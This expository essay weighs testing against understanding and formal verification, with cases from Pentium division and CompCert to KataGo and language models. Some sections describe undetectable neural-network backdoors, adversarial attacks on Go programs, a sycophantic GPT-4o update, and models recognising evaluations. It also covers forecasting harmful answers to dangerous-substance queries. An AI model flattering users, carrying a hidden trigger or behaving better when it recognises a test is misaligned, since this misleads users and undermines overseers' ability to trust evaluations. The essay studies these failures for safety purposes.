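Another of Claude's finds that month depended less on understanding. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing in Ghostscript, a program that processes documents. Claude then read the history of changes to the code. SC Media reports that it found an earlier security fix and looked for similar flaws elsewhere. This takes knowledge of the code, but it is closer to using a record of past mistakes than to understanding how the whole program works.

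### What a proof costs

The traditional objection to formal verification is that it takes too much work. The Core i7 work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. A team that tested the same cluster would have been about as large, or perhaps slightly smaller. But Intel could reuse years of earlier proofs, which most software projects don't have.

The TimSort proof took about 2.2 million steps, and the KeY tool found all but about 5,000 of them automatically. Most of the 5,000 were routine, such as hiding irrelevant formulas from the tool, and only a few hundred (5% to 10%) required ingenuity. People also had to write 460 lines of specification for a file of 928 lines. They had to repeat some work, because a small change to the central invariant could mean proving whole parts of the program again almost from scratch.

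By 2026, AI models could do much of the routine part of a proof, as Claude did in Ilya Sergey's verification of part of the Move language. If the TimSort proof is typical, the routine part contains at least nine-tenths of the manual steps. The number of steps is only a rough guide to the effort, since one new idea may take longer than a hundred routine steps. Checking the proof still takes little effort, whoever writes it.

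Specifications have not become easier to write in the same way. Intel's verifiers missed the three faults that reached the chip and two more that other tests caught before manufacture. They attributed three of the five to incorrect specifications and the other two to work they had not finished in time. AI that writes proofs faster could help with unfinished work, but a valid proof of the wrong specification would still pass the checker.

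### Tests as a source of clues

Supporters of testing can reply that several of these discoveries began with a program going wrong. Coe started from Kaiser's list of wrong answers, and Bloch learned of the overflow from a user's broken program. Big Sleep had only a vague idea of the SQLite flaw until its query crashed the program, and the crash came from a slightly different fault than the one it was looking for. Its explanation became clear and accurate only after the crash.

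Tests also correct accounts that are already in use. Intel's verifiers turned their assumptions about the rest of the chip into automatic checks and ran them during ordinary simulations of the whole processor. The checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive, any of which could have made a proof worthless.

The reply shows that a program is hard to understand without running it, which is a good reason to keep testing. It does not undermine premise 4, which is about what an account can settle once someone has it. Kaiser's list covered 23 divisions, while the rule about six ones rules out the error for most of the 2 × 10^31. With TimSort, understanding helped testing, since the group learned from the failed proof which list to test.

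Running a program is also the best way to tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible. Coe had never seen the circuit he was explaining, so his explanation could have been just an ingenious guess, but anyone with a Pentium could check one of its predictions with a single division.

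## Where understanding and proof fall short

Critics have raised two objections to premise 4, the claim that knowing a program's structure can settle untested cases. Some accept the proofs but doubt that a proof about a mathematical object can settle what a physical machine will do. Others argue that, for some programs, an inspector could read every line and learn no more than a tester would.

### Fetzer's objection

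In 1969, Tony Hoare wrote that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program purely by deduction from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer rejected this in a 1988 article, "Program Verification: The Very Idea", claiming that nobody can verify a program even in principle. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, set out Fetzer's argument and the main replies. Fetzer argued that mathematicians can prove facts about an algorithm with certainty because it is an abstract object, but a running program is part of a complex physical system, and knowledge of physical systems comes from observation and is always uncertain. He concluded that attempts to guarantee reliability by proof were fruitless and could do a good deal of harm.

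Many computer scientists wrote angry letters in response to Fetzer. One letter, printed as *Editorial Process Verification*, complained that he had misstated the goal, since verifiers do not promise an absolute guarantee. Bevier, Smith and Young replied that their goal was highly accurate prediction. They argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function that describes it is small, and that anyone who thinks it fatal must also give up physics. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refuted in a few lines the claim that verification is flatly impossible. A verifier compares a program with a specification, and any program provably meets a specification that demands nothing. However, this shows only that verification is possible for a specification nobody would want.

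Barwise thought both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. A proof of correctness is a theorem about a model of a computer, and it applies to a real computer as far as the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise considered models of computers better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. Fetzer was therefore right that a proof cannot make anyone certain about a machine, but that is not a reason to abandon verification, just as it is not a reason to stop calculating satellite orbits. Regehr's eleven tests likewise covered only one compiled copy of his C program.

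Barwise worried more about the computer's surroundings. Many faults in released software arise because its designers did not foresee a situation or a way of using it. Proving that a whole system does its job would require modelling its users too, including what they believe about the program. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter that Barwise's quotation of Hoare had left out the words "in any given environment".

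The logician Paulson (2025) notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that people who verify the design of a secure system usually make an assumption about its surroundings, namely that nobody can break its encryption. He argues that someone has to deal with every such assumption, though not necessarily by proof. Fetzer's argument doesn't show how often such assumptions are false, but researchers can find out by looking for faults in verified software.

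### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which came with a machine-checked proof. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol, or set of rules, to keep the copies consistent when a server crashes or the network loses a message. Programmers often implement these protocols wrongly. The researchers read the code and tested it with duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and other mishaps. They found 16 faults, none of them in the protocols, although they had spent more than eight months looking for faults there.

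Eleven of the faults were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. For instance, Verdi's servers saved a copy of their data after every 1,000 events. The shim erased the old copy before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between could lose data.

Another of the eleven involved a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function called itself once for each request that a server had missed. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up ran out of the memory kept for unfinished calls and crashed. The proof did not cover how much of this memory the function used, a gap similar to the one in Bentley's proof of binary search.

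Two faults were in specifications. IronFleet discards duplicate requests so that it does not carry out a request twice when a client sends it twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the feature. IronFleet's developers said they had known about this and did not consider it a fault.

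The other three faults were in the verification tools. IronFleet's version of the program that searches for proofs came with incompatible libraries and crashed. A second tool, which read the results, stopped at the first message, before the report of the crash. These two faults made IronFleet's tools approve any program, even one containing a false assertion.

The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol faults among 555 reports. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. But all four had protocol faults, which makes the absence of such faults in the verified systems more impressive. The researchers attributed this absence to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its proved properties only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification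 or the verifier, happens to hide it.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

A larger experiment with compilers gave a similar result. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared their outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong, so the researchers did not need to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

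One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces does what the C program should do. Csmith found six faults that made CompCert produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not yet cover. In one test, CompCert got the opposite of the correct result when comparing −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1. Its main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

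Two more faults came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432, although the lowest value that fits is −32,768. The assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, caught the mistake.

Csmith also found faults in every other compiler's middle stage, which rewrites a program to make it run faster. It found none in CompCert's, where the proof covered these rewrites. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find wrong code.

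The other compilers show how much testing can achieve without proof. In an experiment with a million random programs generated by Csmith, version 2.7 of the compiler LLVM produced wrong code in 0.03% of tests. The rate was 0.0002% in version 2.8, after LLVM's developers had fixed more of the faults Csmith found. However, this means the same generator had both guided the repairs and produced the test programs. Csmith also did not generate programs that used text, fractions or functions that call themselves, so the figures are weak evidence about such programs.

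The two studies suggest that testers of verified software should concentrate on the places where a proof relies on something unproved. In the distributed systems, the parts where faults occurred typically totaled only a few hundred lines, while each system had 20,000 lines or more. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test only the unproved parts and the proof's assumptions about them. The tools detected 13 of the 16 faults.

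Testers can also use mutation testing to check a specification, by seeing whether damaged versions of the program still pass verification. A tool that made random changes to the program rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification, taking an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts depending on which function it changed. Testers can check a verifier similarly, by giving it claims known to be false.

### Verified software in 2026

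*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) repeats the experiment on a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents had both written and verified. One of their theorems, checked by Lean, is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The tester removed the proofs so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then told Claude to attack the library. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory faults in the verified code.

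It did find a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files, and a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then writes far more data than the allocated space can hold.

The evidence from cryptography is less favourable. Karthikeyan Bhargavan's company develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. In February, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reported that recent faults in libcrux had all been in unverified code. It also reported that an earlier library, HACL*, had had two faults in its specifications in nine years of use.

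*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs that were supposed to have been verified. They included a wrong constant and a false proof about how the library converts data into bytes. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but Amazon documented more clearly what its proofs covered. Users who know only that a library is "formally verified" cannot tell which parts still need tests.

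### Faults in the proof checker

Every machine-checked proof also depends on the program that checks it. CompCert's proof uses a checker called Coq, in which people have found about one critical fault a year. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) nevertheless thought it very unlikely that such a fault had let an error into CompCert. CompCert's designers would have had to exploit the fault by accident, in code that looked normal to readers, and the resulting error would have had to be rare enough to escape testing.

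This argument assumes that nobody is looking for a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a deliberate exploit of Lean, which has a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits proved one result from the definition and the other from the compiled code, and so proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was a few lines long.

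The fault lay outside the kernel, the small program that checks each logical step. The proof used an option that trusts compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption when a user asks what a proof depends on. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. But an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find the next such fault, much as StrongDM's agents found a way around a narrow test. Löb's theorem prevents the checker from proving itself trustworthy, and it also limits systems that approve their own rewrites.

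### What Rice's theorem rules out

The other objections concern programs that may be impossible to understand, even as mathematical objects. The best-known result is a theorem Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

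Suppose we had a method that could determine, for every program, whether it doubles each number it receives. Take a program, P, and write a new one that receives a number, runs P, and then returns twice that number. The new program doubles numbers if P eventually finishes, and never answers if P runs forever. We could therefore use the method to find out whether P finishes. But Alan Turing had already proved that no method can do this for every program. The same construction, with small changes, works for the other properties the theorem covers.

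The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program doubles numbers, or from building a method that handles many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest. A verifier can reject every program submitted without a proof it can check, so the programmer has to write a program that can be proved correct. Yudkowsky made the same point with his example of chips.

Rice's theorem is also about programs with unlimited memory. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) explains that the theorem does not apply to circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. A circuit with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs, and trying them all determines what it computes. With 100 input bits this takes about 10^30 runs, so the difficulty with circuits is the amount of computation.

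### Whether looking inside a circuit helps

In 2001, the cryptographer Boaz Barak and six colleagues proposed a version of Rice's theorem that takes the amount of work into account, now called the *black-box hypothesis*. It concerns properties that depend only on what a circuit computes. The hypothesis implies that if an inspector can efficiently decide such a property by reading the circuit, a tester can too, knowing only the circuit's size and its answers to chosen inputs. "Efficiently" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. If the hypothesis is true, premise 4 fails for efficient methods that have to work on every circuit.

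An important property for testing is whether any input makes the circuit output 1. Suppose an engineer combines a program with a test oracle to make a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the program gives a wrong answer. The program then has a failure exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. A tester may need to try all 2^n inputs to find out whether one does. Nobody has found an efficient way to tell by reading the circuit, or proved that none exists. Proving the black-box hypothesis would show that there is none. It would also settle the most famous open question in computer science by showing that P, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, differs from NP, the class whose solutions it can check efficiently.

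*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) examines what would follow if the hypothesis were false. It conjectures that there would then be a fairly efficient way to tell whether any circuit ever outputs 1, and proves this for several kinds of counterexample. The simplest involves determining whether a circuit outputs 1 for an odd number of inputs. A tester has to try every input to find out, because changing the output for a single input changes whether that number is odd or even.

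Suppose an inspector could read a circuit and efficiently tell whether the number of inputs that make it output 1 is odd or even. The inspector could then test whether a circuit ever outputs 1 by adding random conditions that an input must also meet. By a known theorem, if some inputs gave 1 before, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one still does. One is odd and zero is even, so the inspector could tell these cases apart. After enough repetitions with new random conditions, the inspector could be nearly sure of the answer.

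If the conjecture is right and the black-box hypothesis is false, engineers could search any circuit for failures without trying every input, which would greatly help verification. In 2021, Chapman and Williams still described the hypothesis as a major open problem.

Even if the hypothesis is true, inspection can help with circuits of a particular kind. Barak and colleagues proved this under the common assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They designed circuits that output a secret when given a description of a circuit that behaves the same way. An inspector has such a description, while a tester who can only choose inputs and observe outputs does not. Like Rice's theorem, the hypothesis therefore applies to methods that must work for every circuit.

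Chapman and Williams proved versions of the hypothesis for inspectors with very little computing power. They start with a calculation f that is too hard for the inspector, and two circuits, one with the property in question and one without it. For any input y, they build a new circuit that first works out f(y) and then behaves like one of the two circuits, depending on the result. An inspector who could tell whether the new circuit has the property would therefore have worked out f(y), which is too hard for that inspector. Someone can therefore hide what a circuit does from an inspector who cannot do the same calculations as the circuit.

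### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A dishonest developer might hide a fault from much more capable inspectors. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that someone who trains a neural network for a customer can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change the network's answer by slightly altering the input with a secret key. For certain simple types of network, no efficient inspector can tell a network with the backdoor from one trained honestly, even if the inspector has all the network's weights and training data. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

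Unlike Srivastava's trapdoor trigger, which is hidden only from testers who see just a model's outputs, this backdoor is hidden even from people who can see everything inside the network. The developer follows the normal training method and cheats only when choosing its random numbers. These look like any other random numbers to an inspector without the key.

This is a counterexample to premise 4 for an inspector who has only the finished network. However, a customer could prevent this particular backdoor by choosing the random numbers and checking that the developer used them. As in Hoare's explanation of reliable software, the customer's confidence would come from knowing how the network was made. The proof covers only backdoors that someone plants on purpose, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar.

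### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety, is more hopeful about inspection. It wants to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Its hopes rest partly on a conjecture it formulated in 2023 and published in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved. They expect, for example, that every digit appears equally often in π. If one digit kept appearing more often than the others forever, for no reason, it would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers suggested that such apparent coincidences always have a reason.

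ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Consider a circuit with 60 input bits and 60 output bits. About 10^12 of its inputs end in twenty zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, about a million of these will produce outputs that also end in twenty zeros, and it would be astonishing if none did. ARC conjectures that for every circuit where none do, there is a short explanation that an efficient checker would accept, and that the same checker would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

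Such an explanation is weaker than a proof, because the checker may accept one for up to 1% of random circuits, nearly all of which lack the property. ARC asks for less than a proof because the property is that none of a trillion inputs behaves in a certain way, and most complexity theorists doubt that claims of this kind always have short proofs.

The conjecture is compatible with Goldwasser's result because a short explanation can exist even when nobody can find it efficiently. For example, the person who planted a backdoor could reveal it immediately by handing over the key. For inspection to work in practice, someone would also need a way to find the explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director called the plan to develop such methods for neural networks "an ambitious bet".

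When ARC published the conjecture in 2025, nobody had proved it, and ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. The evidence for it is slight. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reported that when small circuits in experiments had the property, the reason was obvious from looking at them. But larger circuits have far more room for complicated reasons. His colleague Jacob Hilton wrote that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, since the property would no longer be a remarkable coincidence. He thought this very unlikely. Outside ARC, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that a plausible extra assumption would make the conjecture stronger.

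ARC has since proposed a more direct comparison between tests and understanding. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents its "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for any quantity a tester could estimate by random sampling, some method that uses the system's structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC's researchers have begun with simple, untrained networks whose weights are random.

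## Trained networks: what tests miss and what inspection adds

An engineer could find the fault in the Zune's date loop by reading it, because a programmer had written each line for a purpose. To make a neural network, engineers instead write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of weights in small steps until the network's outputs score well on examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what happens inside neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that people specify how such systems learn but not what they learn. An engineer can't find a fault by reading the weights one at a time, because no single weight is right or wrong by itself.

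Coverage is also of little use for testing trained networks. In a simple network, every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test runs every line of code. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, lists the lack of adequate coverage measures among the problems of testing AI systems. Testers can only sample a network's behaviour, and two well-documented failures show what samples can miss.

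### A weak player that beats KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so premise 2 holds.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and 64 visits are enough to make it better than any human. People also had a theoretical reason to trust it, because an idealised form of self-play provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

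Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented these passes and trained another attacker.

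The new attacker used a simple encircling strategy. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost the whole ring at once. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and more than 97% against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo searched with 10 million visits per move, the attacker won 72% of games.

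The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. But human experts have learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

Ordinary play had given little warning of this. KataGo's developers rate its networks by playing them against one another, and had recorded more than two million such games by late 2026. If none of those games had been lost through a surrounded ring, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such losses below about 1.4 per million games against similar opponents. That bound would not apply to an opponent who sets out to build rings.

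However, Wang and colleagues found the failure by testing. Their search was guided by the network's responses and required no account of how the network works. It used less than 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo. Their result is strong evidence for premise 3 as it applies to ordinary tests, and also evidence that a determined search can find failures those tests miss.

### Nine rounds of repairs

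After the strategy became known, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against these networks and tried two defences of their own.

In one of these, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final network beat all the attackers from earlier rounds in most games, but an attacker trained in a last round still beat it, as did a separate attacker that had not been trained against the intermediate versions.

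| Defended network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

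The separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the network it beat. The defences made the attacks harder, especially against deep search, but didn't remove the weakness.

The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and this might have explained why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program on a transformer, the design behind language models, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gets no practice against a threat that none of the copies creates.

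People see the rings in these attacks as minor variations on one idea and find them no harder to defend against than the original. After one explanation, a person can recognise the danger in a ring of any size, much as one loop invariant covers every sorted list. The retrained networks could defend against the rings they had trained on but lost to slightly different ones. The researchers could fully describe the attack strategy, but they did not understand the network well enough to predict which rings it would misjudge.

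KataGo's public training run moved to transformers in August 2026, and its developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The attacks above were trained against older networks, so their win rates don't apply to the new ones. But Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to have solved the problem.

Two events in the summer of 2026 show that a Go program can be very strong in ordinary play and still be easy to trick. In July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). In August Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately foolish, messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026)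 does not say whether he meant the encircling strategy, and his remarks in a livestream are weaker evidence than a published series of games.

### An update that users liked

KataGo's weakness appeared only when an opponent looked for it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. This fault showed in ordinary conversations within days. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

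OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. The company used sets of prepared questions to measure the model's ability, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The results of the prepared tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version.

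Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

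The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles a software fault that appears only when two settings are combined, except that OpenAI tested the combination before release.

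The tests missed the failure because of a problem with the test oracle. The A/B test judged replies partly by whether users approved of them, and people often approve of flattery. Premise 3 does not explain the miss, since the failure wasn't rare. A larger trial would only have made the wrong verdict look more certain. OpenAI's published Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for that part.

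The expert testers noticed something by using the model, and nobody needed to inspect the network's weights to notice the problem. The case therefore supports better judgement of behaviour more than inspection. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural concerns even when the measurements look good. The new tests cover a known failure, but for subtler changes the company expects its tests to sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

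Current language models can also often distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, even if the questions match what users ask.

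### Forecasting failures from near misses

The best reply in defense of testing is to get more information from each test. Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions to a language model and none produces a dangerous answer. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but a million users' questions could still produce up to 3,000 dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurs.

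Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer most of the time and a harmful one occasionally. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the question's *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test records only whether the sampled answer was harmful. Two questions with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion will probably both get harmless answers, so the test is unlikely to distinguish them.

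Even a tiny probability of a harmful answer matters. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. In practice, much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so estimating it requires predicting how high those probabilities will be when millions of people ask questions.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. It is roughly the probability to expect for the worst of n questions. A test with 1,000 questions can measure Q(100) directly and give a rough value for Q(1,000), but it can't measure Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues assume that the highest probabilities follow the rule

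−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive numbers that depend on the model and the kind of question. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), because under this rule the scores of the worst questions fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. Testing ten times as many questions has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The rule says that each further factor of ten reduces it by a third again, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst question in 10,000 should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. (The real method uses ten points, so that one unusual question has less influence on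 the line.)

The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. The method assumes that the scores follow the Gumbel type, whose upper tail produces a straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They wrote 100,000 questions about each substance with the help of another model, and tested four versions of Claude. To measure tiny probabilities without sampling many answers, they mostly calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful answer, or a revealing keyword in it.

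The new method used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 questions were used to forecast the highest among 90,000. Underestimates give a developer false reassurance. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

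Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a developer can use the forecasts to judge whether a failure is likely among a hundred thousand questions before any has occurred. The forecasts go further than the 3/n rule by adding an assumption about how the worst cases grow, and they can be wrong if that assumption is false.

The method requires the test questions to come from the same population as the questions asked in use. It was tested against people who keep asking similar questions, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than it forecasts. The forecast also depends on ten measurements, so a different set of questions can change it noticeably.

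A more basic limit is that the test has to contain near misses. The Zune's date loop had none, because it was certain to freeze on one date and never froze on the others. Every date in a clean test would have had a failure probability of exactly zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. A language model with a hidden trigger could behave in much the same way, giving no unusual answers until the exact trigger appears. Guided fuzzing has a similar limit, because it too depends on signs of progress towards a failure.

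### Later work on rare failures

OpenAI has tried to make the test questions more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the beginnings of past conversations, has a new model continue them, and counts how often the model misbehaves. A public collection of conversations was a much weaker guide than the company's own traffic. Even recent traffic may be out of date, since people start using a more capable model for new tasks, and an old conversation may not give the model a chance to use a new tool. The method also depends on accurate graders and estimates very rare behaviours poorly.

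*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers to a single question. It makes an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal values as it runs, so that harmful answers become common. It then samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each by how likely the original model would be to produce it. If the unsafe version gives some answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in ten million, each occurrence counts as a millionth of one. Testers can then use a modest number of samples to estimate a risk that would take millions of ordinary tests to observe.

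With this method, the researchers found that a model can seem safe when tested on a question but still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer. A test can miss an answer this rare, but it is likely to appear among the huge number of answers the model gives in use. The method needs the model's weights, so it isn't a black-box test. It also uses another model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model might miss harmful answers from a capable system.

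*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists about ten recent attempts at the same problem and says that direct testing still lacks the resolution to measure rare, severe behaviours. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead adjusts the model to suit the forecast. It splits its training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for real use, then trains the model so that Jones and colleagues' method predicts results on the large set from results on the small one. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write only programs that people could reason about, and this is a similar idea applied to statistics. A model trained on one set of tasks might still fail unpredictably on another.

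### Proofs about every input

For small networks, inspection can prove that a property holds for every input in a region at once. Most such proofs concern networks built from *ReLUs*, units that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A network with one input x and two ReLUs shows how this works. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, x − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3. The first unit's total is never negative in that range, so it always passes on x. The second unit leaves two cases:

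- If x is at most 1, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1.
- If x is more than 1, the output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is less than 1.

The infinitely many inputs now fall into two cases, and in each case the network is a simple formula. But the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU.

Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, applied this reasoning to ACAS Xu, an experimental system for keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. The system's table of advice took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft, so its designers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows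 up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

One property required the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder was 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left. Katz's program searched for a counterexample, meaning five numbers within the stated ranges for which another instruction scored better. It first ignored the ReLU rule and solved the remaining linear equations, which computers do quickly. When a unit's input and output broke the rule, the program adjusted them, and it split the unit into its two cases only if repeated adjustments failed. Many units had only one possible case in the region, like the first unit in the small example, so they needed no split. The program eventually showed that no counterexample existed.

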